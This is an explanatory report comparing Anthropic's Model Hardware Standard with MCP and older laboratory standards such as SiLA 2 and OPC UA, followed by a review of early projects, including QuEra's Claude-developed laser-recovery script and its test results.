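Anthropic's wording suggests that MHS can work without MCP, because "such as" makes MCP one example among several. The list of three routes doesn't settle the question, since a command-line program could still send MCP messages internally. But the partners' accounts also fit a standard that works without MCP. Strands Agents treats MHS as a network option alongside Zenoh and Amazon's cloud, and describes the integration without mentioning MCP. In that library, a developer passes a robot directly to the agent as a tool in the agent's own Python program. As noze describes the shared dictionary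 from which MHS grew, programs can also read it without sending messages to an MCP server.

"Built on" is also Forlini's own phrase, not a quotation from Anthropic. One of the two Anthropic employees Forlini interviewed may have said something similar, perhaps meaning that MHS builds on the experience of MCP. Until Anthropic publishes the specification, nobody outside the preview can rule out that MHS reuses part of MCP's message format. On the evidence so far, Buntz describes the relationship better, calling MHS a "hardware counterpart" to MCP that is "not limited to MCP".

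*Model Hardware Standard*, from the technology blog Digital Matters (2026), concludes that a company with MCP servers still needs someone to write the drivers for MHS, and that a laboratory without MCP software can use the same drivers from the command line or a script. Both conclusions follow from Anthropic's description.

MHS sets rules for how separate machines communicate, which makes it a protocol, so Digital Matters goes too far when it argues that Anthropic is shipping a driver and not a protocol. A driver is software for one device, but MHS also includes a common format that lets devices and agents find one another on a network. Arco Bast of Janelia told Buntz that "any device that speaks MHS can talk to anything else that does".

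### One command through MCP

Suppose a researcher tells an agent to set an incubator to 37 °C. An incubator is a cabinet that keeps cell cultures at a steady temperature. *Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS)* (Adi, 2026) lists one among the devices pictured on the MHS website.

The table follows the command from the model to the incubator and back. It is reconstructed from the published descriptions, but the tool name, the MHS command and the incubator's own command are invented.

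| From | To | What passes between them | Who defines the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Harness | A request for the tool `write_setting`, with the inputs "incubator", "target temperature" and 37 | The model's developer |
| MCP client in the harness | MCP server | A `tools/call` message with the same inputs | MCP |
| MCP server | MHS driver | Write 37 to the target temperature | MHS |
| MHS driver | Incubator | `SP1=37.0`, after checking 37 against the limit | The manufacturer |
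| Incubator | MHS driver | `OK` | The manufacturer |
| MHS driver | MCP server | The write succeeded | MHS |
| MCP server | MCP client in the harness | A result with the text "Target set to 37 °C" | MCP |
| Harness | Model | The same text, added to the conversation | The model's developer |

The model never handles `SP1=37.0`, and the incubator needs no MCP software. If the laboratory buys another manufacturer's incubator, only the driver has to change, as long as the new driver uses the same name for the target temperature.

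If the model requested 370 degrees by mistake, the driver would refuse the command, and the MCP server should return a written explanation so that the model could try 37. But the server can only pass on a useful explanation if the driver provides one, and Anthropic has not described what a driver returns when it refuses a command.

Anthropic also hasn't explained where the MCP server comes from. Each driver might include one, or a single server might represent every MHS device in the laboratory. A single server looks simpler, because all the drivers accept the same basic commands. With that design, a laboratory with six devices would need six drivers but only one MCP server.

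Separate servers would also create a naming problem. MCP tool names should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers, so two incubators could each offer a tool named `set_temperature`. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises applications to tell such tools apart, for instance by adding a server identifier to each name. It also warns that two servers may have the same name.

A laboratory may want to let some people's agents read temperatures but not change them. If the MCP server is remote, a gateway (a program that screens network traffic) can enforce this rule. In the July 2026 revision, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained, each request carries the tool's name in a header, where a gateway can read it without opening the message. The server's author can have some inputs copied into headers too, such as the name of the device. MCP allows this only for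 text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, which excludes a temperature setting that accepts 36.5 as a number. A gateway that reads only headers can therefore control who changes an incubator's temperature but not what temperature they set, so the driver has to enforce the temperature limit.

The same revision standardised labels that track a request from the AI application through the MCP server and into any software the server calls. Anthropic has not said whether MHS drivers support these labels. If they do, a technician who found the incubator at the wrong temperature could trace the change back to the conversation that caused it.

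### The same command in a code file

An agent can also put the command in a script. This version is again a reconstruction, with invented names:

```python
incubator = find_device("incubator")
incubator.write("target_temperature", 37)

minutes = 0
while incubator.read("temperature") < 36.8:
    wait(minutes=1)
    minutes += 1
    if minutes == 90:
        alert("Incubator is still below 36.8 °C")
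        break
```

The model writes this text once, and the harness saves it as a file and runs it. The script then sends each command to the driver, which passes it to the incubator, and each reading comes back the same way. None of these exchanges involves the model or an MCP message. The harness can close, and a technician can run the same file the next morning without any AI.

If the incubator takes 40 minutes to warm up, the script reads the temperature 41 times, including once at the start. An agent that checked just as often through MCP would make 41 tool calls, and the model would have to process every result.

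But the script can respond only to problems its author anticipated. If someone leaves the incubator door ajar, the script waits 90 minutes before sending an alert. An agent might notice after 15 minutes that the temperature had stopped rising at 29 degrees, and ask someone to check the door. A laboratory can combine the two methods, since Anthropic describes the three control routes as working together. An agent could start the script from the command line and check the temperature through MCP every ten minutes.

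### The two standards point by point

| | MCP | MHS |
|---|---|---|
| What it connects | AI applications to software tools and data | AI agents and ordinary programs to devices, and devices to one another |
| Main unit of description | A tool, which is one action | A device, with its measurements, settings and limits |
| Discovery | The application requests a list of tools from each server the user has connected | Agents and devices find one another across a network |
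| Who writes the description | The server's developer | Whoever writes the driver, plus the user, who can add tags |
| Where state lives | On the server, often under a handle that the model passes back | In the device, which the driver can read |
| When the model is not running | A server can finish a long job it has already started | Scripts can keep operating devices, and devices can keep exchanging data |

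A client can send MCP's `server/discover` request only to a server whose address it already has. An MCP server can notify subscribed clients when its list of tools changes, so a server that represents a laboratory could announce a new incubator this way. It would first need some other way to learn that the incubator had arrived, such as MHS discovery.

State also works differently in a physical device. A shopping server can create a separate basket for each conversation, but two conversations cannot set different temperatures in one incubator. If one agent sets it to 37°C and another then sets it to 30°C, the first agent's cells cool down, and neither agent finds out unless it reads the setting again or MHS notifies it. A person could also change the temperature by hand.

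Adi describes a shared memory dictionary of device states as part of MHS. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention one, but Strands Agents lists shared state among the functions of an MHS network. The standard therefore probably includes some way to share state, though not necessarily the dictionary that Janelia uses.

An ordinary program can send MCP's `tools/call` messages without a model, so the two standards differ less on this point than the table suggests. But MCP servers have no common set of actions. One calendar server may offer `createCalendarEvent` and another `add_event`, with different inputs. A model can read both descriptions and use either tool, but a script written for one server will fail with the other. MHS drivers all accept read and write, which makes it easier for ordinary software to use them. MBF Bioscience, for example, is designing its microscope driver for other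 programs as well as for AI agents.

Shared commands may not be enough to make devices interchangeable. If one driver calls the setting `target_temperature` and another calls it `setpoint`, the incubator script works with only one. Tetsuwan Scientific's software converts a general instruction into the settings of a particular centrifuge, which suggests that MHS does not standardize settings across all centrifuges.

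### What carries over from MCP

Both standards replace many separate connectors with one adapter for each system, but an MHS adapter may need more work after the manufacturer finishes it. A company that runs a remote MCP server can give all its users the same description. An incubator manufacturer can write one driver for a product, but each laboratory may have to add tags about its own unit, such as a top shelf that runs half a degree warm.

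In both standards, part of the description is in ordinary language so that a model can use a system it has not seen before. An MCP description explains an action, for example "Sets the incubator's target temperature in °C." The note about the top shelf describes the machine and matters whichever action the agent takes. An MCP developer could add the note to a tool's description or offer it as a resource, but MCP doesn't require such facts, and they could end up in a different place on every server.

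Discovery carries over only in part. Both standards let an agent learn what a system can do after connecting to it, but MHS also helps the agent find the system.

Neither standard depends on one company's model. Adoption by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft has shown this for MCP. Jonah Cool, who leads partnerships for Anthropic's science work, told Forlini that the aim is similar for MHS: "We want to avoid vendor lock-in for scientists." However, Anthropic's announcement names no model except Claude, so outsiders have little evidence of how well other models work with MHS. Strands Agents could help test this, because its users can change an agent's model without changing its tools.

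### What MHS adds

The main addition in MHS is the driver. MCP standardises the messages that reach a server and leaves everything behind the server to its developer. A developer who connects an incubator through MCP alone still has to decide how to talk to the incubator, which settings to offer and which temperatures to refuse. MHS gives these decisions a common form. The driver still has to use the device's own API, though to the agent it may look as if a single interface has replaced the devices' separate APIs, which is how SiliconANGLE describes it.

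MHS also has a set place for physical facts. SiliconANGLE gives the example of the wavelengths a sensor can detect. An agent that knew them could avoid choosing a fluorescent dye whose light the sensor would miss. If the agent had only a command to take a reading, it might get a valid result of zero and conclude that the sample contained nothing.

Anthropic designed MHS so that devices can work without a model once an agent has set them up. An MCP developer can build something similar, but has to supply the program that keeps making the calls and adapt it to each server's tools.

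### Does Kemeny's analogy hold?

Alek Kemeny predicted that MHS would do for hardware what MCP did for software, The Next Web reported. MCP's success would be hard to match. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) called it "the industry standard for connecting AI agents to applications" and reported that monthly downloads of its development kits had quadrupled that year. Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which makes software monitoring tools, said in a comment published by the Model Context Protocol project that agents now make nearly 20% of all interactive queries at Honeycomb each month.

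The analogy holds for the basic incentive. A manufacturer that supports MHS makes its device available to every compatible agent, just as a software company makes its product available by offering an MCP server. Each driver becomes more useful as more agents support the standard, and each agent becomes more useful as more devices support it.

It is a less reliable guide to how quickly MHS will spread. A software company can often build an MCP server on top of an API it already has, and all its customers can use the server the day it goes online. A manufacturer that writes an MHS driver still has to get it into laboratories, and an incubator bought fifteen years ago may have no programmable interface. Kemeny told Forlini that scientists will eventually buy devices that work with MHS "out of the box". Anthropic is helping manufacturers add MHS to existing products, but laboratories would still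 have to update or replace the equipment they own.

Taken literally, the analogy also undersells MHS. Janelia's researchers started with direct connections between devices, which have no counterpart in MCP.

Kemeny's other comparison, between MCP and USB, may suit MHS better. A USB keyboard identifies itself to the computer as a keyboard, and the computer can then use a general keyboard driver it already has. This works because USB defines classes of device, such as keyboards and storage drives, with agreed commands for each. If MHS defined a class for incubators, with an agreed name for the target temperature, the script above could run on any manufacturer's incubator. Anthropic has not said whether MHS has such classes.

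## Why did Anthropic not rely on MCP alone, or on an existing instrument standard?

Anthropic has not publicly explained why it created a second standard instead of extending MCP. Its announcement of MHS mentions MCP twice, both times as a way for agents to reach devices, and names no other instrument standard. Anthropic has described the problems it wanted to solve, but any explanation of why MCP could not solve them has to be inferred from how the two standards work.

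### The reasons Anthropic gives

Anthropic says that laboratories lack a common way to connect AI agents to equipment, that their devices have incompatible interfaces, and that much operating knowledge exists only in manuals or people's heads. Jonah Cool told Forlini that scientific equipment often "suffers from proprietary solutions that are very brittle". The Next Web quoted Cool as saying that in many cases "the science doesn't happen because you can't use the equipment."

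These are good reasons to want a standard, but none of them shows a fault in MCP. A laboratory could write an MCP server for each instrument and copy the important parts of the manual into the tool descriptions.

MCP's July 2026 revision, which removed sessions, came too late to explain why Anthropic didn't rely on MCP alone. QuEra, which builds quantum computers, had already deployed MHS that spring, according to its *Holding the Light* (2026). A protocol without sessions does seem a poor match for a device like a heater, which keeps its target temperature between commands.

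Anthropic's engineers may have expected the change, since a proposal to remove MCP's handshake dates from 2025. But keeping sessions would not have helped much, because two agents with separate sessions would still have to share the same heater.

### How much time the model adds

A robot can spend more time waiting for a model than moving. *NIMO Controller* (Yoshikawa and Tamura, 2026) gives an example workflow in which a robot mixes red, blue and yellow liquids to match a target colour. For each liquid, the robot moves to the supply, draws some up, moves to the mixing well and releases it. One mixture therefore takes 3 × 4 = 12 commands.

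If a model requests each of the 12 commands for a mixture separately and takes three seconds each time, it adds 36 seconds per mixture. For the workflow's twelve mixtures, the total delay is 432 seconds, or just over seven minutes.

Three seconds is a plausible assumption. In *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, dos Reis and Dravid (2026) timed five openly available models on tasks with a simulated microscope. Four had median times of roughly one to three seconds per task, and the fifth took about 42 seconds. Some tasks involved several commands, so a single command could be faster. The researchers ran this comparison only once.

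Seven extra minutes may not matter when mixing colours, but at QuEra, electronics correct a laser's frequency within microseconds. Three seconds is three million microseconds, so no current language model could make those corrections itself. Instead, code that Claude wrote supervises the electronics and steps in when the laser loses its frequency. MHS let Claude develop that code on the real laser.

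The delay comes from the model, not from MCP. An ordinary program can send the same twelve MCP calls one after another without consulting a model. If each call took five milliseconds, which is plausible for a server on the same computer, all twelve would take 60 milliseconds. So the need for speed is a reason to let scripts run the devices, but most of those scripts could still use MCP.

MCP's delay becomes a problem when devices have to react to one another within milliseconds. If the message that a microscope's stage has stopped arrives five milliseconds late, a camera that takes 1,000 pictures a second will have taken about five pictures in the meantime. Shared memory, which Janelia uses, avoids most of this delay.

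The amount of data matters too. A four-megapixel camera that takes 30 pictures a second, at two bytes per pixel, produces about 240 megabytes a second. MCP sends images as text, which makes them about a third larger and raises the total to about 320 megabytes a second. A server could send the model a link to the pictures instead, but another system would then have to transfer them.

### Devices that depend on one another

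MCP servers answer clients, and *LAP* points out that the protocol gives them no way to contact one another directly. A developer could build an MCP client into the camera's server so that it could call a tool on the stage's server. But that code would have to be written for the particular stage, because another manufacturer's server might use different tool names. With six devices, this could bring back the fifteen separate links that a standard is supposed to replace.

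MBF Bioscience says it supports MHS because of this kind of coordination. For example, a researcher might want to see which neurons respond when a mouse under the microscope gets a drop of water. At 30 images a second, a timing error of a tenth of a second would match the water to an image three frames away from the right one. The equipment needs accurate timing whether or not an AI agent is involved.

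A physical device also differs from most software in that only one user can sensibly control it at a time. Two agents cannot run different scans on one X-ray instrument at the same time. *LAP* proposes a lease, in which an agent requests exclusive use of an instrument for a limited time and receives a token that it must include when it submits a task. If the agent crashes and stops renewing the lease, the lease expires and another agent can use the instrument.

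An MCP server could issue a similar token as a handle, but each server's author would have to design the system, and agents would have to learn a different version for every instrument. This is a fair argument for a common rule above or below MCP, but not yet for MHS, because Anthropic has not said whether MHS has leases.

*LAP* overstates MCP's limits when it says that an MCP tool's schema can't express any of an instrument's special properties. Its own example uses JSON Schema to limit an X-ray scan to angles between 5 and 120 degrees. MCP tools also define their inputs in JSON Schema, so an MCP tool could include the same limit. *LAP* also describes tool calls as instantaneous, although MCP has had a way to handle long jobs since November 2025.

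### Laboratories that already use MCP

Several research groups have connected instruments to AI agents through MCP without using MHS. Two systems from 2026 show how far this can go.

At Northwestern University, dos Reis and Dravid built NUANCE-MCP, an MCP server for electron microscopes with 30 tools. The server checks each input before sending anything to the microscope. In one test, the researchers told an agent to tilt the stage to 95 degrees. The server rejected the command because the limit was 80 degrees. The agent reported this and suggested an angle within the limit. For longer analyses, four separate tools let an agent start a job, check its progress, fetch the result and stop it.

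NUANCE-MCP passed all 120 tests that did not involve a language model. When a model had to choose the tools, it passed 12 to 15 of 15 tests, depending on the run, and sometimes put the steps in the wrong order. All these tests used a simulated microscope. The researchers left out results from real instruments because of an intellectual-property disclosure, but they note that an earlier system, TEM Agent, had already used MCP with a real electron microscope.

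NUANCE-MCP has a layer of adapters beneath its MCP tools because most microscope manufacturers' APIs work only inside the manufacturer's own program, so a separate MCP server cannot use them directly. Every adapter accepts the same commands and passes them on in the form its microscope's manufacturer requires. It also lists what the microscope can do, so an agent can check before starting. A developer can add another manufacturer's microscope by writing a new adapter, without changing the 30 MCP tools.

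This adapter does much the same job as an MHS driver. NUANCE-MCP therefore shows that an agent can operate a microscope without MHS, but also that MCP leaves a translation problem for someone to solve. The researchers solved it for electron microscopes, but an incubator or a robot arm would need a different set of commands.

In Japan, Yoshikawa and Tamura built NIMO Controller, which uses MCP for a whole automated laboratory. Both the robots and the software that chooses the next experiment have MCP servers. The researchers tested it by having a robot arm and an electronic pipette mix colours.

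An agent in NIMO Controller can call one tool at a time, normally with the user's approval for each call. For longer procedures, it writes a workflow like the one with twelve commands for each mixture. The software checks that the workflow uses real tools and valid inputs, and sends any errors back to the model to correct. It then displays the workflow as blocks that the user can rearrange. Once the user starts the workflow, an ordinary program makes all the MCP calls without the model.

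This is very close to what Anthropic describes for MHS code files, and it answers most of the speed argument. The researchers also chose it to reduce cost, because a model has to process text for every tool call. Their software still has limits. A tool that reports an experiment's result to the planning software must return a single number. The software also has no authentication, so the researchers advise users to keep the servers on a private network.

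Different robots can run the same NIMO workflow only if their MCP servers use the same tool names, which MCP does not supply.

### Would an extension of MCP have been enough?

Anthropic could have proposed a common set of tools for hardware as an extension of MCP. For example, every hardware server might have had to offer these four:

- `list_devices`, to show which devices are available
- `describe_device`, to return a device's measurements, settings, limits and notes
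- `read_value`, to get a temperature or another value
- `write_value`, to change a setting

This would look much like MHS to an agent. A script could set an incubator's temperature with `write_value` no matter which company wrote the server, as long as the companies also agreed on a name for the setting. Email and calendar servers could omit the extension, just as they can omit MCP's Tasks extension if they have no long-running jobs.

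A similar project already existed when Anthropic announced MHS. According to *LAP*, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released the Science Context Protocol in December 2025. It extends MCP with a central hub, records of experiments and a common driver layer for devices. It already had more than 1,600 tools, including both software and equipment.

The Science Context Protocol shows that a group can extend MCP to cover laboratory hardware. It is also evidence for part of Anthropic's approach, because its designers added drivers instead of leaving all the work to individual MCP servers. According to *LAP*, its main drawback is that agents reach every instrument through the hub. If the hub fails, agents may lose access to all the instruments. An extension with the four tools above would not need a hub.

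Such an extension would still not let a camera follow a moving stage through shared memory. Anthropic could have left that to a separate system and used MCP only for the agent, but there would still have been two standards, with a smaller one for the devices.

Anthropic may also have wanted control over the design, since the Agentic AI Foundation now looks after MCP. Anthropic and its partners could change a separate standard in private preview without asking the foundation or breaking existing MCP servers. Anthropic has not given this as a reason.

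The history of MHS suggests a simpler explanation. According to noze, the standard grew out of Janelia's shared dictionary. If so, Anthropic started with a system that already connected devices and made MCP one of the ways for an agent to use it, rather than starting with MCP and finding that it needed a replacement for hardware.

### The standards that laboratories already had

Anthropic overlooked decades of work when it claimed that there was no standardized way to integrate laboratory devices. The standards organisation ASTM published a standard called LECIS in 1999 (Layne, 2001, *Firepower in the Lab*). LECIS defined how laboratory equipment should behave and which messages should coordinate it.

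SiLA 2 (Standardization in Lab Automation) is a more recent standard with many of the functions that Anthropic describes for MHS. In a technical note, SiLA (2016) explained that it based SiLA 2 on HTTP/2, a web standard that it expected to remain in use for decades. It wanted the technology to be available on every popular development platform and to work on devices with little memory.

A SiLA 2 instrument describes itself through files called feature definitions. A simplified definition for an incubator might contain this:

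```text
Feature: Temperature control
  Command: Set temperature
    Input: target temperature, number, in kelvin
  Property: Current temperature
    Value: number, in kelvin
    A program can subscribe to changes
```

A control program can read this definition to learn which command to use and what input it requires. It can then set the temperature and follow the current value as the incubator warms up. *LAP* explains that SiLA 2 instruments also announce themselves on a local network, as many printers do, so that control programs can find them without a list of addresses. The programs exchange messages through gRPC, a widely used system for calling functions on another computer.

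SiLA 2 definitions can specify a unit and a permitted range for an input, and one of the standard's core features lets a client lock an instrument for its own use. *LAP* is therefore too harsh when it lists a lack of physical limits and of any way to reserve an instrument among the weaknesses of SiLA 2. Its criticism that manufacturers fix the definitions at design time is better founded, because the definitions then leave out what only the laboratory knows, such as a warm top shelf in its incubator.

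OPC UA comes from industry, where engineers use it to connect machines, controllers and monitoring software. The OPC Foundation's *OPC UA Interoperability For Industrie4 and IoT* (2023) dates OPC UA's present design to 2007. OPC UA is also an International Electrotechnical Commission standard.

An OPC UA device presents its data as connected items called nodes, as *Analysis and Review of Use Case Representations in OPC UA Companion Specifications* explains. An incubator could have one node for its current temperature and another for its target. A program would read the first and write 37 to the second. OPC UA has therefore had the two basic MHS commands, read and write, for years.

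The 2026 edition of the OPC Foundation's guide says that OPC UA provides the "how" of device communication, while other organisations define the "what", so OPC UA does not specify which nodes an incubator should have. For laboratories, the Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) defines common ways to represent an instrument's working parts, the programs it can run, its results and its current state.

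| | SiLA 2 | OPC UA with LADS | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it describes a device | Feature definitions with commands and properties | Connected nodes of agreed types | A driver with read and write commands, and a reference file |
| How programs find devices | Devices announce themselves on the local network | Devices can register with a discovery server | Drivers use a standard format, but Anthropic has not published the method |
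| How messages travel | gRPC over HTTP/2 | OPC UA's own protocols | Not published |
| Main intended user | Conventional control software | Conventional control software | AI agents, with conventional software also supported |

noze finds the real novelty of MHS in the last row, because its device descriptions are meant for a language model. SiLA 2 and OPC UA can hold written descriptions too, but their designers mainly wanted programs to exchange data correctly. A program that always runs the same incubator does not need a note about the top shelf, because the programmer can allow for it. An agent using the incubator for the first time does need one.

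The consultancy ABI Research expects MHS to serve first as a communication protocol, like a more intelligent OPC UA. It doubts that factories will use MHS widely for automation, because they need equipment to behave exactly the same way every time. MHS code files could meet that need.

### Why the older standards did not solve the problem

Even with these standards, a researcher cannot buy six instruments and expect them to work together. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials automatically, the control software runs 28 devices of 16 types. *LAP* reports that each type needed its own hand-written adapter and that the devices used five kinds of connection in total.

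Using SiLA 2 did not remove this work. *LAP* describes a project in which laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka together made and tested more than 1,000 candidate materials for lasers. Their software used SiLA 2 to control devices, but the teams still had to build custom connections between the sites.

Part of the problem is that a standard helps a laboratory fully only if all its equipment supports it. According to Oxford Global's *Standardisation in Lab Automation*, one obstacle is that some manufacturers don't accept a standard. If half of all instruments supported SiLA 2 and a laboratory chose six without checking, the chance that all six supported it would be 0.5⁶, or less than 2%. Even if 90% supported it, the chance would be only 53%. Most laboratories would still need somebody who could write a custom connection, and that person might then write all the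 connections that way.

Manufacturers also have little reason to be the first to support a standard. Doing so costs money, and few customers will ask for it while their other instruments don't support it. A manufacturer that sells its own control software might lose sales if customers could easily combine its instruments with a competitor's.

It is hard to say exactly how widespread SiLA 2 is. SLAS, a professional society for laboratory automation, invites users to rate standards from 1 to 5 on its website. SiLA scores 4 for adoption and 3 for vendor support, while the older data format Allotrope ADF scores 1 for both. These ratings are opinions and do not show what share of instruments support either standard. Developers still maintain SiLA 2. noze found that they had updated its C# software on 27 August 2026, the day Anthropic announced MHS.

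In a master's thesis with the drug company Roche, Berger examined whether SiLA 2 and LADS could meet the needs of different instruments. Berger notes that many research laboratories still combine manual and automated work, often with software from individual vendors. Roche's support for the study suggests that existing standards had not already solved the problem.

Standardisation has worked better at large X-ray facilities. *LAP* reports that 26 of the 28 experimental stations at one Brookhaven National Laboratory facility use the same software, Bluesky and Ophyd. Ophyd represents detectors and motors in a common form, so scientists can write an experiment without using each device's own commands. Other facilities in the United States, Canada and Britain have adopted it too. Unlike most small biology laboratories, these facilities have specialist staff who can write and maintain the device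 software.

AI agents could change this by writing the drivers, so that a laboratory would not have to wait for a manufacturer or hire a programmer. But an agent could also write a SiLA 2 server, which would help both standards. MHS has an advantage only if its drivers are easier to write or manufacturers are more willing to support it. Anthropic's partners include several large manufacturers, and others may want to join so they can sell equipment for use with AI.

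### What a laboratory would lack without MHS

A laboratory could build much of what MHS offers from older standards. It could use SiLA 2 for the instruments that support it and write SiLA 2 servers for the rest. Another program could turn each SiLA 2 command into an MCP tool. Most of the translation would be automatic, because a SiLA 2 command and an MCP tool both have a name and a list of typed inputs. The laboratory could also keep a text file for each instrument, with its weight, quirks and anything else an agent should know, and offer the file as an MCP resource.

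The text files would solve the problem of knowledge hidden in manuals and people's heads. For this, Anthropic needed a common format for the files and a rule about where to keep them, not a new driver layer. Both could have been added to SiLA 2 or MCP.

Incompatible interfaces require a driver layer to translate general commands into the ones each device accepts. SiLA 2 could have been that layer. A new one makes sense if it is much easier to add to a device, and two basic commands sound easier to support than a full set of feature definitions, but outsiders cannot test this until Anthropic publishes the specification. A simple driver could also move the work rather than reduce it, since somebody still has to explain the settings of an instrument that has 200 of them.

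The need for fast exchange between devices justifies a new layer better than the slowness of models does, since a script can call SiLA 2 or MCP without a model. Both SiLA 2 and MCP send messages between a client and a server, which takes longer than reading a value from shared memory. This difference can determine whether an experiment on Janelia's microscopes works, though it would hardly matter in a laboratory that only moves samples between an incubator and a plate reader.

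Safety is another reason to put checks in a driver. NUANCE-MCP checks commands in its MCP server, so a script that contacted the microscope's adapter directly would bypass the checks. A driver can apply the same limit to every command that passes through it.

Anthropic could still use the older standards. A SiLA 2 instrument has a programmable interface, which is all that MHS requires, and its feature definitions list its commands in a form software can read. A single general driver could therefore make many SiLA 2 instruments available through MHS, and laboratories would only need to add their own notes. Anthropic has not announced such a driver.

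## What do the early MHS projects show?

Anthropic shared MHS with a handful of laboratories and companies while developing it, and its announcement describes six of their projects. QuEra has also published a long account of its project. Most of the figures for the other projects come from noze's digest. The people who ran the projects chose the tests and reported the results themselves, and a failed project would probably not have appeared in the announcement.

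### A laser that can settle on the wrong frequency

QuEra's quantum computers use lasers to control individual atoms. According to noze, the laser in this project has to hold its frequency to roughly one part in a trillion. A clock that accurate would take about 30,000 years to drift by one second. Temperature, vibration and air pressure keep pushing the laser off its frequency, and a feedback system corrects it. The laser is "locked" while the feedback system is holding it at the right frequency.

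The laser has a coarse filter, a finer filter and a piezo, a component that moves very slightly when its voltage changes. The piezo makes the fastest and smallest corrections. The filters let the laser settle only at certain frequencies, called modes. A large disturbance can make the laser jump to another mode, too far away for the piezo to bring it back. The laser may then stay steady at the wrong frequency and look locked.

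To recover the lock, somebody has to move the coarse filter far enough to force the laser out of the wrong mode, ease it back quickly to catch the right one, and check the result against an absolute wavelength reference. This takes an expert five to ten minutes, plus the drive to the laboratory if the lock breaks at night.

### How Claude developed the recovery script

Four QuEra specialists had already written a recovery script by hand, but it could handle only the failures they had thought of. noze reports that the script repeated the steps a person takes at the bench, took about 150 seconds per attempt and worked 58% of the time.

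Accounts differ on how long that script took to write. QuEra gives two to three weeks in both its technical account and its press release, QuEra (2026), while noze reports several months. The difference matters for judging MHS because the MHS project also took weeks. If QuEra's figure is right, Claude and MHS produced a much better script than the specialists did, but not necessarily in less time.

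Claude worked on a dedicated test system with about $700,000 of equipment. As noze describes the cycle, a fresh instance of Claude took each of four roles:

1. Propose a change that might make recovery faster or more reliable.
2. Write the change into the script.
3. Run the script on the real laser and log every step.
4. Read the log and decide what to change next.

The cycle ran hundreds of times overnight with nobody present. By morning, recovery took about six seconds and succeeded in 96% of the development run.

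Most of the improvement came from replacing the fixed sequence of steps with a decision tree. A much simplified tree, with invented steps, might look like this:

```text
Is the beam blocked?
  Yes: wait until it returns, then lock again
  No:  is the wavelength still right?
         Yes: adjust the piezo and lock again
         No:  sweep the coarse filter, catch the right mode, lock again

Report success only if the lock signal and the wavelength are both right
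```

If the frequency has barely moved, a script like this adjusts only one or two controls, whereas the specialists' script went through the whole sequence every time.

QuEra says its engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. Since the cycle ran unattended at night, they must have reviewed much of the work afterwards. Evgeny Ostroumov, who led the laser side of the project, stopped the agent more than once from spending effort on ideas that looked right but were wrong.

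According to noze, Claude could not diagnose hardware faults because it understood the equipment only through software. It also often waited for a person's confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, which left some experiments paused all night. The team accepted these delays, commenting that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough".

### 700 trials without a model

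No language model ran during the final test. The controller is a fixed script that Claude wrote and people can inspect, so the result measures how well that script works rather than how well Claude can operate a laser in real time.

QuEra tested seven types of disturbance, including a blocked beam, vibration, electrical noise and frequency jumps of different sizes, with 100 timed trials of each. In this blind test, the script received no information about the disturbance and had to identify it from the instruments, then choose a recovery. The script returned the laser to its target in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds when the wavelength had not changed, and roughly 10 to 14 seconds in the hardest cases.

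QuEra attributes all five misses to one condition of the test rig, which it does not identify, rather than to the script's logic. The script reported each miss as a failure, and the laser was back on target before the next trial. The script never reported a wrong mode as a success. For a quantum computer, avoiding false successes may matter more than gaining the last fraction of a percent in success rate, because an operator can respond to a reported failure, while a false success could spoil a calculation that takes days.

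If the 700 trials were independent, the true success rate would probably lie between 98.3% and 99.7%. But five misses with a common cause are not independent, and the rate could be lower on a rig where that cause occurs more often. QuEra also does not say how the misses were distributed across types of disturbance. If all five involved the same type, the script's success rate for that type was 95%.

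The disturbances in the test appear to have been the same kinds that Claude practised on. The project's unplanned faults give better evidence of how the system handles the unexpected. The test system was in a working laboratory, where people walk past, and over the weeks of the project the laser jumped to another mode on its own 43 times. The system recovered every time without help. An expert would have needed between three and a half and seven hours in total to make these recoveries. With only 43 cases, though, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. The press release credits the AI agent with these recoveries, so the finished script may not have performed them all.

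noze says the script already runs in production. QuEra does call it a production script, but wrote in August that it had validated recovery on the test system and that live machines would come next.

### Tuning the laser

In separate work, QuEra had Claude improve the quality of the lock. Twelve settings determine how the feedback system responds to errors, and the best value for one depends on the others. Trying only three values for each would give 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. Claude made about 12,500 evaluations, first to find which settings mattered and then to search among those. After each adjustment, it recalculated the noise across the whole frequency range. If a setting broke the lock, the system restored the previous setting.

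QuEra reports that the tuning cut the remaining frequency noise by a factor of five. Before that, the unattended laser lost its lock 1.6 times an hour. Afterwards, it ran for about 19 hours without losing lock. At the old rate, it would have lost lock about 30 times in that period.

noze gives different figures. Its digest says that the error signal fell from 15.7 millivolts, under a specialist's tuning, to 1.55 millivolts after 363 experiments in 16 unattended hours, an improvement of about ten times. The two accounts may describe different measurements of the same work. They may also describe different runs, because QuEra reports that Claude later tuned the laser at a second wavelength in one night and left that lock about ten times quieter. Neither account explains the difference.

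Both figures also have a weakness, because a feedback system can make its own error signal look quiet while the laser's light remains noisy, for instance by correcting for noise in its sensor. QuEra therefore measured the laser with an instrument outside the feedback loop. The specialist first retuned the same laser from scratch, by the usual method and without seeing Claude's result. The team then measured the laser with Claude's settings and with the specialist's.

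Claude's settings and the specialist's gave indistinguishable results over most of the frequency range. But the specialist's settings had left a resonance near 220 kilohertz, where the feedback made the laser noisier than with no lock. Claude's settings reduced the noise there about a thousandfold, and a measure of the spread in the laser's frequency fell from 58 to 21 kilohertz.

On that measure, Claude's settings were about 2.8 times better than the specialist's. The gain came from Claude finding a flaw that didn't show up on the instruments a specialist normally watches. A specialist who checked the whole range might also have found it, but doing that by hand after every adjustment would be slow. Unlike the recovery script, the tuning procedure still needed Claude to be running when QuEra published its account.

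### Carnegie Mellon's repeated experiment

The Carnegie Mellon researchers wanted to measure dose-response curves, which show how an effect changes with the amount of a substance. They used serial dilution, in which each sample is weaker than the one before, for example 200, 100, 50 and 25 micrograms per millilitre. A liquid handler prepares the samples, a robot arm carries the plate and a plate reader measures it, while cameras monitor the equipment.

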